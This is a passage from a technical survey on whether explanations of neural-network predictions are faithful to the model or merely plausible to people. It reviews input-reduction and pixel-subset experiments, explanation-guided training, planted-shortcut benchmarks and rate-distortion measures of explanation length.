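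Here y is the model's original answer, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. Attribution methods usually highlight the words with the highest importance. Feng and colleagues instead repeatedly deleted the least important word and recomputed the importance of the rest, for as long as the model gave the same answer. They followed several deletion paths at once to find the shortest possible remainder. In principle, the remaining words should be the ones that matter.

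Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to neural networks for three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI. This left an average of 2.27 words of a SQuAD question, 1.50 words of an SNLI sentence and 2.30 words of a VQA question. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still picked "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

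For each task, crowd workers then attempted 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the full text and another saw the reduced text.

| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA (% correct) | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, sentence follows (% correct) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, sentence contradicts (% correct) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
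| SNLI, neither (% correct) | 55.4 | 52.7 |

By design, the model gave the same answers to the original and reduced questions. Workers had little preference between the reduced questions and questions of equal length made by deleting words at random.

In another example, a paragraph gives the places where two football teams practised for the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The least important word was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model still answered correctly with almost the same confidence. An attribution that gave "Broncos" a score near zero would look absurd but be accurate. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model, not the interpretation method.

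The reduced question "did" is harder to interpret. As a rationale, it has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the zero of a rationale that preserves the score exactly. The model also had the whole paragraph, so "did" was enough only in combination with it. The model could find the answer without most of the question, which is a serious flaw in a question-answering system, but this does not show that it ignored "Tesla" and "money" when they were present. Methods that delete one word at a time from the full question tend to highlight sensible words. Both findings can be correct because they concern different altered inputs.

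The experiments also showed that some explanations did not match how the model worked. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. A heatmap suggests that the model adds up fixed contributions from each word. This model combined words in a more complicated way, so a heatmap that was accurate for the full question could be badly wrong for the same question without one of its words.

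### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the model's confidence in its class above a threshold when an average colour covers everything else:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

At each step, the search covers the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, ships and birds. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so 5% is about 51 pixels.

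The network ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the full test photographs correctly. When Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the search, it still classified 94.8% correctly, and its average confidence was slightly higher than on the full photographs. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people attempted 100 photographs reduced to the best 5% of pixels and averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for people on full photographs. The four probably did better than guessing because of colours, such as blue for sky or sea.

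On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an image's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders, away from the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

However, some of the strangeness came from the search. The sufficient pixels for one CIFAR-10 network clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs, and Carter and colleagues traced this to how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. A faster search found different sufficient pixels for the same kind of network. Any set that passes the threshold is sufficient, but a picture can contain many such sets, and the search method partly determines which one is found. Readers who assume the model used only the highlighted pixels will therefore be misled, even though those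 pixels are sufficient.

### Whether the altered inputs are to blame

One objection is that nobody trains a classifier on photographs with 95% of the pixels covered, or on questions that consist only of the word "did". Hase and colleagues argued that the output for such unfamiliar inputs may depend heavily on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

The transfer results of Carter and colleagues support this objection. One ResNet18 classified the pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks were far less accurate on them. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, got 25.8% right, and two networks of other designs got 29.2% and 27.5%. If the pixels contained the evidence that any good classifier learns from these photographs, the second ResNet18 should have done much better.

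The result was different for text. Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI sentences, reduced using one network, to a network of another design. The second network gave the same answer as the first 81.3% of the time, while guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third of the time. Both networks had apparently learned something similar from the data. SNLI has known flaws of this sort, since other researchers had trained models to do well on it without showing them the first sentence of each pair.

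Carter and colleagues answered the objection by reducing every training photograph to its best 5% of pixels, training new networks on the results, and testing them on reduced test photographs. The test inputs now resembled the training data, and accuracy remained high, with a new ResNet18 reaching 95.0%. They concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the whole collection.

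Their figures for mixed pairs of networks suggest a less interesting explanation.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full photographs | Network trained on the chosen pixels | Usual accuracy of that design on full photographs | Accuracy on the chosen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet20 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.6% |

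ResNet20 was more accurate when trained on the 5% of pixels selected using ResNet18 than it usually is with all the pixels. ResNet18 was less accurate than usual when the pixels were selected using a less accurate network. Accuracy depended more on the network used to select the pixels than on the network trained on them. The most likely reason is that the selection itself reveals the first network's prediction, because the search keeps whatever supports that prediction. The new networks may have learned largely to recover it.

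Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem because a random choice carries no information about the class. A ResNet18 trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels classified 51% of images correctly, about five times the rate expected from guessing. So a few scattered pixels contain a good deal of evidence that people cannot use, though far less than the 95% suggests.

Retraining also produces a different network from the one being explained. A ResNet18 trained only on the chosen pixels classified just 21% of full photographs correctly, and Carter and colleagues accept that it may rely on different features from the original network.

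Feng and colleagues responded by changing the model's behaviour on the reduced texts. They continued training each model on two goals together, maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary texts x. The second rewards high entropy, H, on reduced texts x̃. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums. This trains the model to give low-confidence predictions when a text no longer contains enough information.

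Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, and on SQuAD it rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. When Feng and colleagues reduced the questions again, 4.97 words remained on average, up from 2.27. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Human F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, well below the 80.6 for full questions. Training on randomly shortened texts did not bring this improvement.

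This is better evidence of where the strangeness came from than the retraining experiment is. The search procedure stayed the same and only the model changed, so much of the original nonsense must have come from the model's overconfidence on uninformative text. But this doesn't show that the model had relied on "did" when given the full question, because its accuracy on full questions was almost the same after "did" alone was no longer enough to produce its answer.

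A change to the model that makes its explanations look better need not make them more faithful. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary image classifier with two kinds designed to withstand noise, which tend to have more plausible heatmaps. They added a small multiple of each heatmap to its image and measured how far accuracy fell. They assumed that a more faithful heatmap would lower accuracy more. One of the two noise-resistant kinds did consistently better when the heatmap was the plain gradient, but noise-resistant networks in general did not have more faithful heatmaps. The test favours gradients, because a gradient is the direction in which a small change has the most effect.

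### Tests on language models

Feng and colleagues tested small networks that each did a single task. Today's language models are trained on far more text and can often reconstruct what is missing, so they might be able to do a task from a fragment that is too incomplete for a crowd worker.

Some recent experiments appear to repeat the 2018 result. In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) scored the words of a prompt with an attribution method and then gave models only the lowest-scoring ones. Without the highest-scoring fifth of its input, OpenAI's o3-mini still judged the sentiment of 91.4% of texts correctly, compared with 95.5% for complete texts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking kept 76.4% accuracy on commonsense questions, down from 88.0%. In mathematics, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 4.0%, presumably because the problems can't be solved without their numbers.

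Raiyan and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the test questions in training, but they also list other explanations, including leftover clues and general knowledge. It is also possible that the models only seemed to answer from unimportant words because the attribution was inaccurate. The scores came from BERT, a much smaller model, and a word that mattered little to BERT may have mattered a great deal to o3-mini.

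Recent models do badly when experimenters choose which words to keep by part of speech. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) cut questions down to nouns, verbs and numbers, and then to nouns and numbers alone. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five sets of questions. Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in some cases to single digits. This is compatible with the findings of Feng and colleagues, who searched separately for a sufficient fragment of each question, because a fixed filter can fail on a question for which some other fragment would have worked.

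In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a search deleted an average of 65% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the output. It deleted the most for the two largest models, at 79% and 86%. But what remains after such a search can still look sensible to people. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), a search deleted words from models' written reasoning while keeping the final answer likely. It removed connecting language early and tended to keep the symbolic calculations, which a person would probably have kept too.

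Text can also be meaningful to a language model but unreadable to people. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) searched for garbled strings that several models could translate back into ordinary sentences, then replaced the background text of questions with such strings. Across a range of models, accuracy was 82% of its normal level on one set of questions and 62% on another. The strings also worked on models not used to find them, unlike the pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues. A faithful explanation of such an answer would correctly highlight the gibberish as evidence.

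A model may also succeed on a fragment by intelligent guessing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. They then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the one item that does not belong in a kitchen. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the missing science question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

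The written reasoning may not describe what the models did, although it passed three checks, including one in which another model could usually predict the answer from it. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, people's failure on a reduced input is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than it was in 2018. Even so, a model that infers the missing question from fragments should assign its answer lower confidence than a model given the full question.

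Models that interpret images are a clear recent example of unjustified confidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. Across six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing picture in detail, and nothing in these descriptions distinguished them from descriptions of real pictures. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell.

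They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it outscored all the leading models tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. These explanations belong in the last row of the four cases, where the model's evidence is strange and the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation that cites a shadow on the lung is plausible, but the model received no X-ray. A faithful attribution could give weight only to the wording of the question, and a radiologist would reject it.

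*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a remedy loosely similar to the entropy penalty. The method pairs each training question with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and rewards the model for declining to answer unless the image is right. After training, the model no longer invented answers for blank images. It still invented some for wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, and it began refusing to answer some questions when the image was valid.

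### How to tell a bad model from a bad explanation

Someone who sees a strange explanation can find out which gap is responsible, but has to test the explanation before drawing conclusions about the model. For example, the letter classifier labels a letter a complaint, and the explanation lists "Tuesday" and "blue".

1. Change the named features and compare the result with the prediction. If the attribution gives "Tuesday" a score of 0.20, then replacing it with another ordinary word should lower the classifier's score by about 0.20. Using natural replacements, or a model trained on texts with gaps, reduces the risk that the unfamiliar input causes the change. If the score barely moves, check whether another word is standing in for "Tuesday" before blaming the explanation.

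2. Run the explanation method again with different random seeds and a different rule for breaking ties. If it returns new words each time while the classifier stays the same, the particular words mean little. They may be a few of many equally good choices, like the pixels along the bottom edge.

3. Try the method on models with known answers. It should recover the weights of a sparse linear model, which Wang and Wang use as their standard of fidelity. It should also give very different results for a trained network and an untrained copy. A heatmap that looks the same for both is showing the picture's outlines and nothing about the network.

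4. If the explanation passes, retrain the classifier on fresh letters from the same source. A word that fitted the first ten letters by chance has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten new ones, so "Tuesday" should disappear. If it returns, it is part of a pattern in the company's post. Perhaps the complaints department stamps the day of the week on everything it receives.

5. Test the classifier on letters from another source, where that pattern should be absent. A large fall in accuracy means that the classifier was relying on a shortcut.

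The first three steps examine the gap between the model and the explanation, and the last two the gap between people and the model. If "Tuesday" passes all five, the classifier may have found a real pattern that people overlooked, or the other source may stamp its complaints too. Someone who knows how both sets of letters were collected has to determine which is true.

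## Whether agreement with human reasons is evidence about the model

Someone who sees a sensible explanation may conclude that the model used sensible evidence and that its output is probably correct. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tested the second conclusion on neural networks that answer questions about pictures. Their analysis used CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. A program writes the questions, so the dataset can record exactly which objects matter for each answer, and these records took the place of human rationales. The networks receive each picture as a set of boxes around its objects, and an attribution gives each box a score.

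Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the boxes' attribution scores and their importance according to the dataset. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They measured fidelity using sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Across whole models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the average plausibility of its explanations was weak, at 0.14 ± 0.19, so the true value could be zero.

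The result for single outputs was much clearer. Ying and colleagues divided about four million outputs into three groups by the fidelity of their explanations. For each group, they fitted a curve to predict whether an output was correct from the plausibility of its explanation. In the highest-fidelity group, outputs with the most plausible explanations were correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible explanations. In the lowest-fidelity group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

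The 90% and 12.5% are the two ends of a fitted curve, and most explanations fall between them. Ying and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be causal. A confusing question, for example, could make a network both use the wrong object and answer wrongly. The standard for good reasons was also unusually reliable here, because a program identified the objects that mattered. Where annotators disagree, an implausible explanation is probably a weaker sign of error.

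### Why fidelity is the condition

The two gaps described in the last section imply that an explanation's plausibility is evidence about the model only if the explanation matches the model.

Suppose a model uses the right evidence for 60 of 100 outputs and the wrong evidence for the other 40. An explanation method reports the evidence accurately for half of each group. For the other half, its explanations don't depend on the model and highlight the main object 80% of the time, much as an edge detector might. Among the 60 outputs with the right evidence, the 30 accurate explanations look right, and so do 24 of the other 30. Among the 40 with the wrong evidence, the 20 accurate explanations look wrong, but 16 of the other 20 look right. In total, 70 explanations look right, and the model used the right evidence for 54 of them (77%). It also used the right evidence for 6 of the 30 that look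 wrong (20%).

| Share of explanations that are accurate | Model used the right evidence, if the explanation looks right | Model used the right evidence, if the explanation looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 77% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If no explanation is accurate, seeing one leaves the viewer's estimate at 60%, which corresponds to the flat curve that Ying and colleagues found for unfaithful explanations. In the second row, an explanation that looks wrong changes the estimate more than one that looks right, because this method rarely produces a wrong-looking explanation by accident. If the method highlighted the main object only 20% of the time when it ignored the model, a sensible explanation would raise the estimate from 60% to 90% instead of 77%. A sensible explanation is therefore weaker evidence about the model when the method produces sensible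 explanations for any model.

A model can use the right evidence and still give a wrong output, for example when it identifies the right object but gets its colour wrong. It can also give the right answer because of a shortcut. As long as the shortcut holds, a faithful explanation can be implausible even though the output is correct.

### Training a model to agree with people

If good reasons tend to go with correct outputs, it seems natural to train models to have good reasons. Explanation-guided learning attempts this by adding a term to the usual training objective:

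minimise L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ · L_exp(ξ(f, X, Y), Ẽ)

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where X is the training inputs and Y is their labels. In the second term, ξ is an explanation method, Ẽ is the human rationale, and L_exp measures how far the explanation departs from the rationale. The number λ sets the weight of this second term.

Other versions use the human rationale to alter the training inputs rather than the explanation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares two goals of each kind, all adapted from Ying and colleagues. For photographs, the rationale is a mask that covers the object, or foreground.

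| Training goal | Added loss | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Outside penalty | the sum of ξ outside the mask | The attribution stays on the object |
| Alignment | 1 − cos(ξ, Ẽ) | The attribution has the same shape as the mask |
| Foreground-only training | the classification loss on x_e, the object on a plain background | The model recognises the object alone |
| Uncertainty training | KL(uniform, f(x_u)), where x_u is the picture with the object covered | The model spreads its probability evenly when the object is missing |

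Here ξ is nonnegative and sums to 1 over the image. The cosine is 1 when two patterns are proportional, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. Foreground-only training adds x_e to the ordinary training images. Both papers call this training goal "sufficiency", but it is different from the fidelity test of the same name.

The two attribution goals differ in what they penalise. Suppose that a picture has four patches and the object covers the first two.

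| Attribution | Outside penalty | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second attribution might accurately describe a model that recognises a boot by its heel, but alignment penalises it more than the first, which puts 30% of its weight on the background.

A model can also satisfy an attribution goal while still relying on a shortcut. In training, the attribution is usually the gradient, which measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model's score is min(1, 2s), where s is the strength of a coloured patch in the corner, from 0 to 1. When s is 1, the score has levelled off, so the patch's gradient and the penalty on it are both zero, even though removing the patch would lower the score from 1 to 0.

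Ying and colleagues trained networks with each goal separately and then with all four together. They tested the networks on questions like those in training and on a set with a different mix of question types.

| Added training goal | Accuracy, usual questions | Accuracy, shifted questions | Plausibility (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Outside penalty | 71.4% | 38.9% | 28.6 |
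| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Foreground only | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| All four | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |
| Random parts of the picture only | 71.7% | 39.1% | 17.3 |

Models can evidently become more accurate without their explanations becoming more plausible. Alignment raised both accuracy and plausibility, but foreground-only training achieved nearly the same accuracy on shifted questions while plausibility fell by almost half. The networks trained on all four goals were the most accurate, yet their explanations were less plausible on average than those of networks with no guidance.

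In the control, shown in the last row, training on randomly chosen parts of each picture raised accuracy on shifted questions by 2.3 points, more than half of the 4.1 points gained from training on the parts that matter. Some of the benefit therefore came from practice with incomplete pictures rather than human knowledge. But the human information did contribute, since accuracy on shifted questions fell to 33.3%, below that of the unguided networks, when Ying and colleagues trained on all four goals with random importance scores.

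### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, whereas Ying and colleagues could not control which ones their networks had learned. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothing and shoes onto unrelated photographs and trained classifiers to name the item. Depending on the version of the dataset, the shortcut was a coloured square in the top-left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole picture. It matched the item's class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

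They trained two designs: ResNet18, a conventional image network that started from random weights, and ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on ImageNet. One test set kept the relationship between cue and class. The other assigned cues at random, so they matched the class in only 10% of pictures, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. As the relationship in the training data became stronger, unguided models did better on the first test set and worse on the second, because they had learned the shortcuts.

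The attribution goals raised plausibility, measured as the share of the attribution inside the object, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points on average. Foreground-only training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved plausibility less. For each goal and dataset, Dembinsky and colleagues reported the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy with random cues. This choice favours accuracy, so the 1.6-point gain seems even weaker evidence that better-looking attributions bring better behaviour.

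Dembinsky and colleagues measured what the models relied on by showing them the object alone and the shortcut alone, then subtracting accuracy on the second from accuracy on the first. Foreground-only training shifted this difference towards the object most reliably, particularly for corner squares and strongly matched backgrounds. It did much less for tints, because a tint also colours the object, so covering the background does not remove it. Many models that improved with random cues got slightly worse on the test set that kept the shortcut, which is to be expected because using the shortcut raises accuracy on that set.

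The plausibility gains also depended on the explanation method. Training had constrained the plain gradient, and the gains carried over well to two other gradient-based methods. They were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and measures the change in the score). One would expect this if some models had changed their gradients more than their behaviour, as in the corner-patch example.

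Neither kind of training reliably raised fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their attribution, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and checked after each step whether the model still predicted the same class:

fidelity = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

After step i of n in deleting the highest-scoring pixels, Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 if it has changed. Lᵢ is defined the same way for the lowest-scoring pixels. The last factor gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17.

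For ResNet18 with backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, foreground-only training improved accuracy with random cues and increased reliance on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With corner squares that matched 95% of the time, combining all four goals also reduced fidelity, while accuracy, reliance on the object and plausibility improved. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the explanation further towards the object than it moved the model.

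That account fits the combined training better than foreground-only training, which does not constrain the explanation. Fidelity may also have fallen because a model that depends on one small square is easier to explain than one that uses the whole shape of a shoe. Deleting the square changes the prediction, and any competent method ranks it first, but the shoe has no single decisive region. Because the comparison is between different models, lower fidelity does not necessarily mean that the method has become worse.

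Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Their evidence comes from small artificial pictures, and they tuned the four goals separately before combining them, which may underestimate the combination's effect. Their results also partly conflict with the earlier experiment, where alignment had the largest effect of any single goal on shifted questions. The networks in that experiment scored whole objects instead of pixels and had no planted shortcut to hide. Alignment may help more in that setting, but neither experiment supports treating a rise in plausibility as proof that a model has changed.

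Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found a mismatch in the other direction in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two, while a box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. In the test pictures the box was in the opposite corner, and an ordinary network got them all wrong. A network trained with everything except the crosses scrambled did well, but its attributions still highlighted the box. The scrambling had kept it from learning to link the box to the answer, so a viewer who rejected it because of those attributions would have rejected a good model.

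In these artificial pictures, attributions closer to the crosses generally went with better results, but this relationship did not hold on medical scans. Viviano and colleagues built two tasks in which a disease was correlated with the imaging site or the angle of view, and used expert-drawn masks. Training with the masks improved accuracy when the correlation changed, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how well the attributions matched the masks.

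### Attention trained on human rationales

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) applied the same approach to text in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, training a network's attention weights to match the words that annotators marked. The network classifies how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. Their added loss was smallest when attention was spread evenly over the marked words and was zero on the rest.

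On MPQA, a collection of text annotated for opinions, the network's accuracy at classifying opinions as positive, neutral or negative rose from 62.4% to 68.7%. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention as an explanation in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. To measure fidelity, Zhong and colleagues found the word whose removal lowered the network's confidence most and counted how far down the attention ranking it was. On average, it was 17 words down. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The trained attention was more plausible and the network more accurate, but the attention was a poor guide to what the network relied on.

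The same training worked well on GFBF, a smaller collection of sentences about whether one thing is good or bad for another. For correct outputs, the average rank of the most influential word improved from 8.5 to 2.0, and accuracy at telling good from bad rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference from MPQA. Rationales in GFBF average fewer than two words, such as "hurt", while those in MPQA average more than four and include words the network may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The fidelity test may also have contributed, because it removes one word at a time and can miss redundant words.

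Later work suggests that the gain in accuracy is not dependable either. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small language models on human rationales in 14 task settings. Average performance over three runs improved in six to eight settings per model, about as many as would be expected by chance if the training had no effect. Most of BERT's improvements held up when they resampled the runs, but none of GPT-Neo's did. The clearest success was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%.

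### Fidelity and plausibility on the same models

Training a model to agree with human rationales may distort the relationship between fidelity and plausibility, so it helps to measure both on models without that training. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* does this for decision models, language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It uses artificial triage notes with planted clinical indicators, such as very low blood pressure. A third of the notes also contain an alarming detail with no diagnostic value.

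The audit compared explanation methods for one small model, Tev1-0.8B, on a question with three levels of urgency. When words were ranked by deleting one at a time, about 55% of the top words fell inside the planted indicators, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. One-word deletion also scored slightly higher than KernelSHAP on sentence pairs with human highlights, at 59% to 57%. Anyone who chose between the two by plausibility would therefore have picked one-word deletion, even though KernelSHAP was more faithful.

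One-word deletion fails on a note about a stroke. The note mentions a sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and adds that the patient wears reading glasses and arrived by ambulance "at a relative's insistence". The symptoms support each other, so removing any single word changed the model's probability of 0.987 by less than 0.01. One-word deletion ranked "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" among the top five words. KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first and "ambulance" second. If that attribution is accurate, the model did respond to "ambulance", and a doctor should know this even though they might object to the word as a reason.

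Comparing the models with one another gives a more favourable picture of plausibility.

| Model | Accuracy on triage notes | Top words inside the planted indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 62.0% | 48.4% |
| d1-3B | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 97.3% | 50.9% |
| Tev1-4B | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| Nimble-9B | 99.7% | 57.8% |

With one exception, the more accurate models had more plausible explanations, even though the last column counts only correct outputs. The rank correlation is 0.94, much higher than the 0.14 that Ying and colleagues found. Their networks were variants of one design trained on one dataset, while these models range from poor to nearly perfect at the task. Plausibility may therefore help distinguish a bad model from a good one, but not two similar models from each other. However, six models and 40 explained notes are not much evidence, and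 the accuracy scores already separate the good models from the bad ones more clearly.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations in explanations that link pairs of phrases, such as a claim and the evidence for it. These explanations still did best on most of the properties tested.

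### What agreement is still good for

Human reasons are most useful for checking single outputs whose explanations have already passed a fidelity test. If such an explanation still looks wrong, that is a good reason to have a person review the output. The check saves work only if people can recognise bad evidence more easily than they can find the answer. A reader can reject "Posting" as a reason without having read the newsgroup message. But anyone who knows which cube a question is about can probably answer it without a network, so the check would save little work there.

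Agreement is less useful for predicting how a model will do on new data. Across about 100 networks, Ying and colleagues found that accuracy on the usual questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted ones. Adding plausibility and fidelity as predictors gave a correlation of 0.861. Ordinary accuracy was a good guide there, but it can mislead when the data contain a planted shortcut, since the models that rely most on the corner square do best on the ordinary test. A faithful explanation that highlights the square would reveal this weakness.

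Plausible explanations are weakest as evidence about a model when its training rewarded plausibility. A developer who has used explanation-guided learning can still test the model with an explanation method that was not used in training, or show it the object and the suspected shortcut separately. The second test is better because it measures the model's behaviour directly, but someone must first guess what the shortcut might be.

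## How much fidelity a short explanation gives up

A person can check a model's reasons only if the explanation is short enough to read, which for most models means leaving features out. The fidelity lost varies widely, depending on how many features the model relies on and whether they act separately or in combination.

### Three models with different costs

The three cases below use the same neighbourhood and linear surrogate as the five-word example, so in an additive model a feature's share of the variation is again its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights.

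Suppose a model has 100 features and adds 0.01 to its score for each one that is on. Each feature accounts for 1% of the variation, so any five features capture 5%, and no explanation method can find five that capture more.

Now suppose that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each half the one before. The squared weights shrink by a factor of four at each step, so the K largest capture

1 − (1/4)^K

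of the variation. One feature captures 75%, two capture about 94% and three capture more than 98%.

Finally, take the exclusive-or of two features, a model whose score is 1 if exactly one of a and b is on and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 half the time whether a is on or off, and the same holds for b. A linear formula can only add up separate effects, and neither feature has one, so the best linear surrogate is the constant 0.5, which explains none of the variation in the score. Allowing it more features would not help. Yet a rationale stating that a is on and b is off determines the output completely. The loss therefore comes entirely from the explanation's linear form, not its length.

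The share of variation captured can be misleading without the size of the errors. The table gives the surrogate's root-mean-square error and compares the surrogate's score at the explained input with the model's. All features are on in that input, except in the exclusive-or, where only feature a is on.

| Model | Features allowed | Variation captured | Typical error in the neighbourhood | Surrogate's score at the input | Model's score at the input |
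|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal weights | 5 | 5% | 0.049 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Halving weights | 2 | 94% | 0.072 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

The explanation of the equal-weights model has a smaller typical error than that of the halving model, although it captures far less of the variation. About half of the 100 features are on in most settings, so the score is nearly always close to 0.5, and a surrogate that used no features would be off by only 0.050. That surrogate would still be badly wrong about the input it is supposed to explain, so a low average error over a neighbourhood doesn't rule out a large error at its centre.

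### The smallest set for a given error

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, used an idea from data compression to define how much fidelity a short explanation loses. Their definition doesn't assume a linear surrogate. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) illustrate the idea with an example in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*. Alice has a picture that a classifier labels "monkey", and she may send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the classifier. Alice should send the pixels that best preserve the classifier's output.

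The number of features sent is the rate, and the expected squared change in the score is the distortion:

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

Here S is the set of features sent, and y is an input that keeps those features from x and takes random values for the others. The rate-distortion function gives the shortest explanation for each level of error:

R(ε) = the size of the smallest S with D(S) ≤ ε

For the three models above, with each unsent feature on half the time, the lowest possible distortions are:

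| Features sent | 100 equal weights | Halving weights | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Keeping the distortion to 0.02 takes two features for the halving model and for the exclusive-or, and 61 for the equal-weights model.

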